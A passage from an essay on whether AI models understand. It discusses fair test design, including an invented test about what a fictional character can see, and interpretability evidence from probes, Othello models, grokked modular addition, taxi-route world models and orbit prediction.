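Cronbach and Meehl said that to treat test items as a sample, the tester has to define the whole set of possible items and sample it systematically. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's calculation also assumes that questions are drawn independently and at random, so we can't conclude anything about a model's understanding of pictures by putting the 97.8% into their formulas. Scores on ActiveVision and ARC-AGI can't be used this way either, because the designers looked for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard.

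We could bias the comparison against people just as easily. Among the questions that Kelly and colleagues first considered, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. An exam made only of long deductions that people had failed would make people look very bad at logic, and it would be no better as a sample. An exam selected for failures can still refute the claim that a system never fails at simple tasks, since one real failure is enough. The exam by Kelly and colleagues can also help compare later models, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions had been collected.

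### A test with its results stated beforehand

A test that avoids both circles should meet these conditions:

1. *Say what understanding means for this test, and use the same meaning for people and machines.* Anyone who would deny that a machine understands after every possible result should say so now, because the test isn't about their disagreement.
2. *Name the other ways to get the right answers, and choose questions where those ways give wrong ones.* The Force Concept Inventory does this for everyday ideas about force. For machines, the list has to include mistakes that people don't make.
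3. *Define the subject and draw the questions from it at random.* They should also be new, so that the model can't have seen the answers.
4. *Give people the same test, with the same instructions and aids.* Chen, Grimm and colleagues mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner's complaint that researchers often compare AI with an idealised human being.
5. *Ask in more than one way, and check the result against other things the ability should make possible.*
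6. *Fix the scoring and the verdicts before anyone sees an answer.* One possible verdict should be that the test hasn't settled the matter.

The fourth condition doesn't require a machine to answer as people do. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 258 psychology experiments into a common format and gave them to 50 models. They closely matched the instructions and materials to those people had received, which helps make the comparison fair. But they measured how closely the models' answers resembled people's, including people's mistakes. In an experiment like the one about Moses and the Ark, a model would score lower for noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

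Suppose a publisher of crime novels wants a model to find witnesses who know things they couldn't have seen. The publisher wants to test whether the model understands what people in a written scene can see, and chooses an ability-based account. The model has to say where a character will look for something, given what she could see. One scene goes like this:

Ana puts a key in a blue tin and sits behind a curtain, facing the tin. The curtain is made of sarn, a cloth that is clear when wet and opaque when dry. The curtain is wet. Tom quietly moves the key to a red tin. Where will Ana look for the key first?

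A test could use pairs of scenes in which Tom moves a key from a blue tin to a red one while a woman sits behind a curtain. The curtain is made of sarn, a cloth that is clear when wet and opaque when dry, and the model has to say where she will look for the key. In the first scene the curtain is wet, so she sees Tom move the key and will look in the red tin. In the second the curtain is dry, so she doesn't see him move it and will look in the blue tin. Sarn is an invented cloth, so the model can't have read stories about it. In half of the pairs, sarn is clear when dry instead, so the word "wet" doesn't give the answer away.

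A model that followed the familiar story of Sally and her marble would say "blue" both times, and one that only tracked the key would say "red" both times. Either would get half the scenes right but no complete pairs, so the publisher counts only complete pairs. Guessing between the tins would get a quarter of the pairs right on average.

A program draws 3,000 pairs at random from a private list of settings, objects, materials and ways of moving things. Before the model sees any, 150 adults answer 20 pairs each. Suppose they get 90% of the pairs right, and the publisher makes that the passing grade. It counts as ridiculous any answer that names a place not in the scene, and allows this in at most one pair in 1,000, provided that the adults kept to the same limit. With Leyton-Brown and Shoham's formulas and 95% confidence, it can then write down the verdicts:

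| Result on 3,000 pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At least 92% right, and no ridiculous answers | The model has the ability |
| At most 88% right, or ridiculous answers in nine or more pairs | The model lacks the ability |
| Anything else | Undecided, so draw more pairs |

The publisher also makes two predictions about a model that passes. The model should be able to choose whether to wet the curtain when told that Ana must not find out where the key is. It should also find most of the impossible witnesses that an editor has planted in unpublished manuscripts. If it fails with the curtain, the publisher should claim only that the model can predict where characters will look. If it misses the witnesses, the scenes were a poor measure of what the publisher wanted to know, even if the model scored highly on them.

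## What the inner workings of models can show

Even if a model passed all of the publisher's test with the curtains, Dr Decode, who ranked EQUATION above the higher-scoring LOOK-UP, would still want to know how it did so. People who prefer an ability-based account also have a reason to look inside the model because, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out, knowing how a system works can justify conclusions about cases nobody has tried.

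### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes lists of numbers, called *activations*, from layer to layer. To find out what information these contain, researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program that predicts some fact about the text from the activations alone. For example, the probe might predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers run thousands of sentences through the model, label each one singular or plural, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe then gets the remaining sentences right, the activations contain the information.

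The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by its own fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A positive total means "plural". With two activations of 3 and 1, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −4, the total is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1, so the output is "plural". Real probes do the same with hundreds or thousands of activations.

A successful probe shows only a correlation between the activations and the fact. If the plural sentences were also longer, the probe may have learned to detect length. A complicated probe may work out the answer itself from other information in the activations. Even if the information is there, the model may never use it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a sceptic's comparison with climate models. Someone could locate jet streams in the output of a climate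 model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say the model understands them.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change its activations and see what happens to its behaviour. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. Random damage to a network would also make it worse at many things, so such an experiment is most convincing when a specific change has the specific effect that the researchers predicted.

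### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections, and they describe three tiers of understanding that a language model might have.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting the different ways one thing can appear. The main example comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Models seem to store many more features than a layer has numbers, so each number helps represent many features. Templeton and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. One feature became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and also when the model was shown a picture of it. Only the bridge produced the feature's strongest activity. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and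 asked the model what its own physical form was, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

This shows that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, and researchers still dispute how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses. Recognising the bridge under many descriptions is also only a small part of what most people would call understanding it.

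*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts to form facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a later Claude model reached "basketball" by at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" made sports in general more likely, and Jordan's name made basketball more likely than other sports. Some facts change while a model is working, and the best evidence that a model can track these changes comes from a board game.

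*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that produces them all. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a small network that learned to do arithmetic.

### A model that keeps track of a board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc that was black three moves ago may be white now, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

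Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening they had left out of its training, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. A nonlinear probe could read the state of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but linear probes did badly, so the nonlinear probe may have computed much of the board state itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues later used linear probes to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and recovered almost the whole board.

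Both groups also edited the activations to change the model's record of a disc, for example by switching the disc's colour. The model then began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. It is hard to see how the edit could have had this effect if the model had relied only on which moves usually follow which, because there would have been no record of the board to edit.

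Nanda and colleagues found that the model relied on the board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because a few rough rules are enough when most squares are full. Beckmann and Queloz warn that Othello is a small closed world in which the moves determine everything, so the result doesn't show that a model could keep track of the world outside.

### How a small network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a single-layer transformer that learned addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). The network saw 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions in training.

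The model soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on questions it hadn't seen, as a system that had memorised its answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training questions, it began to answer nearly all the unseen ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network did it:

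1. It turns each number into an angle. One step on the clock is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°, so 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combines these using formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives the sine and cosine of the total, 401.4°, which is the same position on a circle as 41.4°.
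3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score, the cosine of the angle between that total and the angle for *c*. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the two angles match. The angle for 13 is 41.4°, so 13 wins.

The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because going round the circle does that. But on one circle, 12 and 14 score 0.998, almost as much as 13. The network therefore does the calculation five times, with angles that go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast, and adds the scores. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 and 14 each score about −2.

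Several kinds of evidence support this description. Terms of the form in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The network did no better than guessing when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, but did slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. These interventions should have had different effects if the network had been using some other method and the circles had been a by-product.

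They could also watch the procedure develop. The network first memorised the answers to the training questions, then gradually built the rotating circles alongside them. *Weight decay*, a penalty in training for large weights, later removed the memorised answers. Scores on unseen questions jumped only during this last stage, when most of the procedure was already in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that "noise" from the memorised answers had been interfering with the procedure.

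So an examiner who tested the network shortly before the jump would have found that it could answer only familiar questions, and would have seen no sign that a general procedure was forming inside it. Believers often claim that a model has an ability it fails to show. In this case researchers could check, and poor performance was hiding real competence.

Beckmann and Queloz think that the network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it replaced thousands of separate facts with the principle that connects them. On a model-based account, that seems right if the target is only addition on this one clock. Nothing in the network connects the numbers with hours or counting, and it couldn't add on a 12-hour clock. The method also appears in another type of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*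 (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on the same kind of sum, with pictures for numbers, learned periodic features that it combines by trigonometry.

### Good directions from a bad map

Other experiments show that a network can predict well without the right model inside. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first explains why legal moves are weak evidence of such a model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

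They then trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of turns through a network of 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to street lengths, and a third from random wandering. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the models produced were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of journeys it hadn't seen.

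Vafa and colleagues added two tests. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same onward routes are open to it, so a model with a coherent map should treat the two alike. If two routes lead to different places, the model should pick out onward routes that are possible from one but not the other. A perfect score on every measure in this table is 1:

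| Trained on | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the taxi's location | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the third model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets, faults that the probe's results had not revealed. They also added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the model's strange map. Vafa said in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that the model was "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn".

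They also forced the models to take detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with other legal ones, the first model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two thirds. The third model coped much better, and still completed 74% of its routes when they replaced three quarters of its turns at random. Pluralists about understanding need cases like this, in which a model handled new problems well although its map was incoherent. On an ability-based account, it understood a good deal about getting around Manhattan, though on a model-based account it didn't understand the layout of the streets.

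Large language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements possible. Newer models may do better.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello models. The one trained on computer-generated games passed, but one trained on championship games failed, although the two had looked equally good on existing tests. Whether a network recovers the board therefore depends partly on the games it is trained on. Tournament players avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games may be less likely to learn the full rules.

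### Planets without gravity

Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new ones almost perfectly.

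They then trained it a little further, to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A second program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the distance. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

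They also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a list of positions and ten of the forces for each of five solar systems, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, and no people took the test for comparison. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, so the result shows at most that the models failed to recognise it in unlabelled data.

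Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found out why the orbit network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, it represented the bins' positions only roughly. Without accurate distances between a planet and its sun, a network has little chance of learning a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates and added noise to the training examples, and their network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the last few positions, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did.

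The reason is that a planet's next position is roughly

2 × (present position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × (time step)².

With only two positions, the network has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force, whereas with a long history it can simply continue the ellipse. So the earlier failure shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that transformers have learned physical laws, not that they can't learn them. However, Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted the network to learn, and limiting it to recent positions steered it toward that law.

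### Several methods at once

A model that contains a good procedure may also rely on others. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated that the answer was around 92, another calculated that it ended in 95, and a third calculated that its last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare the model to a large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

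Researchers have found a circuit, a small group of connected parts, that follows the logical form of an argument regardless of its subject. But other parts of the model respond to whether the sentences sound plausible, and these can override the circuit. The model is then less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer to the argument about fruit whether the model followed the logic.

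Beckmann and Queloz think that people differ from models because people can override their shortcuts and try to explain as much as possible with a few principles. In their view, this makes human understanding more trustworthy. This describes physics well, but it less clearly describes everyday thought. People tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, and most people's explanations of how a zip works are full of gaps. It would be fairer to compare how often people and models rely on the better method when it conflicts with a shortcut.

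Memorisation can be at least partly separated from the rest of what a model does. Merullo and colleagues identified and removed the weights that matter only for particular inputs. The model then recited much less of its training text and got worse at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning was largely unaffected. The claim that the model had only memorised things was therefore true of only some of what it did.

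### Choosing which mechanism counts

None of these experiments shows which mechanism amounts to understanding. Beckmann and Queloz looked for mechanisms that connect things because they had already decided that understanding consists in grasping connections. Two people could agree about every weight in the addition network and still disagree about whether it understands addition. One might say that the rotating circles constitute an understanding of this kind of addition, and the other that the network is only multiplying cosines. If each defines understanding to fit a verdict they had already reached, their test is as circular as the two teachers' verdicts on the probability exam.

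One solution is to count whatever mechanism explains success on new cases. This is reasonable, but it uses an ability to decide which mechanisms count. Chen, Grimm and colleagues raise a similar worry about definitions that require a world model to have useful effects on behaviour. Anyone who holds a model-based account that differs from an ability-based one must be prepared to say that some system which handles every new case still doesn't understand, because it handles them in the wrong way.

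Another solution, requiring the mechanism that people use, is hard to apply because nobody knows in enough detail how people add. Teachers have never needed to know. If brain scans showed that one pupil pictures a number line while another adjusts a sum she remembers, neither would lose marks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that networks, too, can use quite different mechanisms for the same sums, depending on their training settings.

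Researchers' findings also depend on what they look for, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello. When researchers used the mathematics that works for addition to examine networks that had learned multiplication on a clock, they saw a tangle of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the tangle came from the method of analysis. The networks turn multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. On a clock with seven positions, for instance, 3² = 9 wraps round to 2, and 3⁴ = 81 wraps round to 4. To multiply 2 by 4, you can add the powers, 2 + 4 = 6, and 3⁶ wraps round to 1, as 8 does. So a failure to find the expected mechanism is weak evidence that a network has no orderly mechanism. Vafa and colleagues accept a similar limit on their method, which can test only for a model of the world that the researcher has specified, so a network that had learned Kepler's ellipses would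 fail a test for Newton's forces.

Researchers can still avoid assuming the answer if they name the mechanism, and say why it matters, before they look. The law firm, for example, could predict that some activations record whether the seller's offer is still open. Switching that record from "open" to "closed" should make the model start answering that the buyer's acceptance came too late, without changing its answers about the price of the van. This prediction could easily fail, and someone who doubts that the model understands contracts could help design the experiment.

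The firm wouldn't scan a newly qualified solicitor's brain, and it would be unfair to require such evidence from a model merely because it is a machine. A better reason to look inside a model is that it may pass an exam with a misunderstanding no person would have, and internal evidence is one way to rule this out. If enough varied behavioural tests had already ruled it out, a firm that defines understanding as an ability wouldn't need the internal evidence.

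### Which denials this evidence can refute

One clear counterexample from inside a network can refute a general claim about what networks can't do. The addition network disproves the claim that a network trained on examples can only memorise them. The Othello model disproves the claim that a system trained to predict symbols can't represent the situation those symbols describe. Both are tiny, so they don't show that a large language model keeps track of an English contract, which would need its own experiment. Internal evidence can also refute claims made in favour of AI understanding. The orbit network is a counterexample to the claim that if a system predicts well, it must have found the underlying law.

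Evidence about a model's inner workings cannot refute Searle's denial that running a program is enough for understanding. He could do the addition network's calculations himself, in his room, using a table of cosines and without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers. A probe also could not satisfy someone who thinks that understanding requires experience, unless there were an agreed way to detect experience from activations.

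Interventions can test only part of the causal-history requirement. They can show that an internal state affects what a model writes about a bridge, but not whether the state is *about* the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz mention an argument by Mollo and Millière that training selects internal states for what they do, much as evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. A state would then have the function of representing something, and could misrepresent it. If the argument is right, it answers Feser's question of how a model's own states could mean anything. But the argument depends on a theory of meaning that probes can't test.

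Vannacci's rule has the same problem with the addition network as it had with EQUATION. Nanda and colleagues have explained the network about as fully as anyone has explained a trained network. On a model-based account, their explanation is the best reason to say that the network understands addition on its clock, but under Vannacci's rule it means that the network's correct answers give us no reason to say so.
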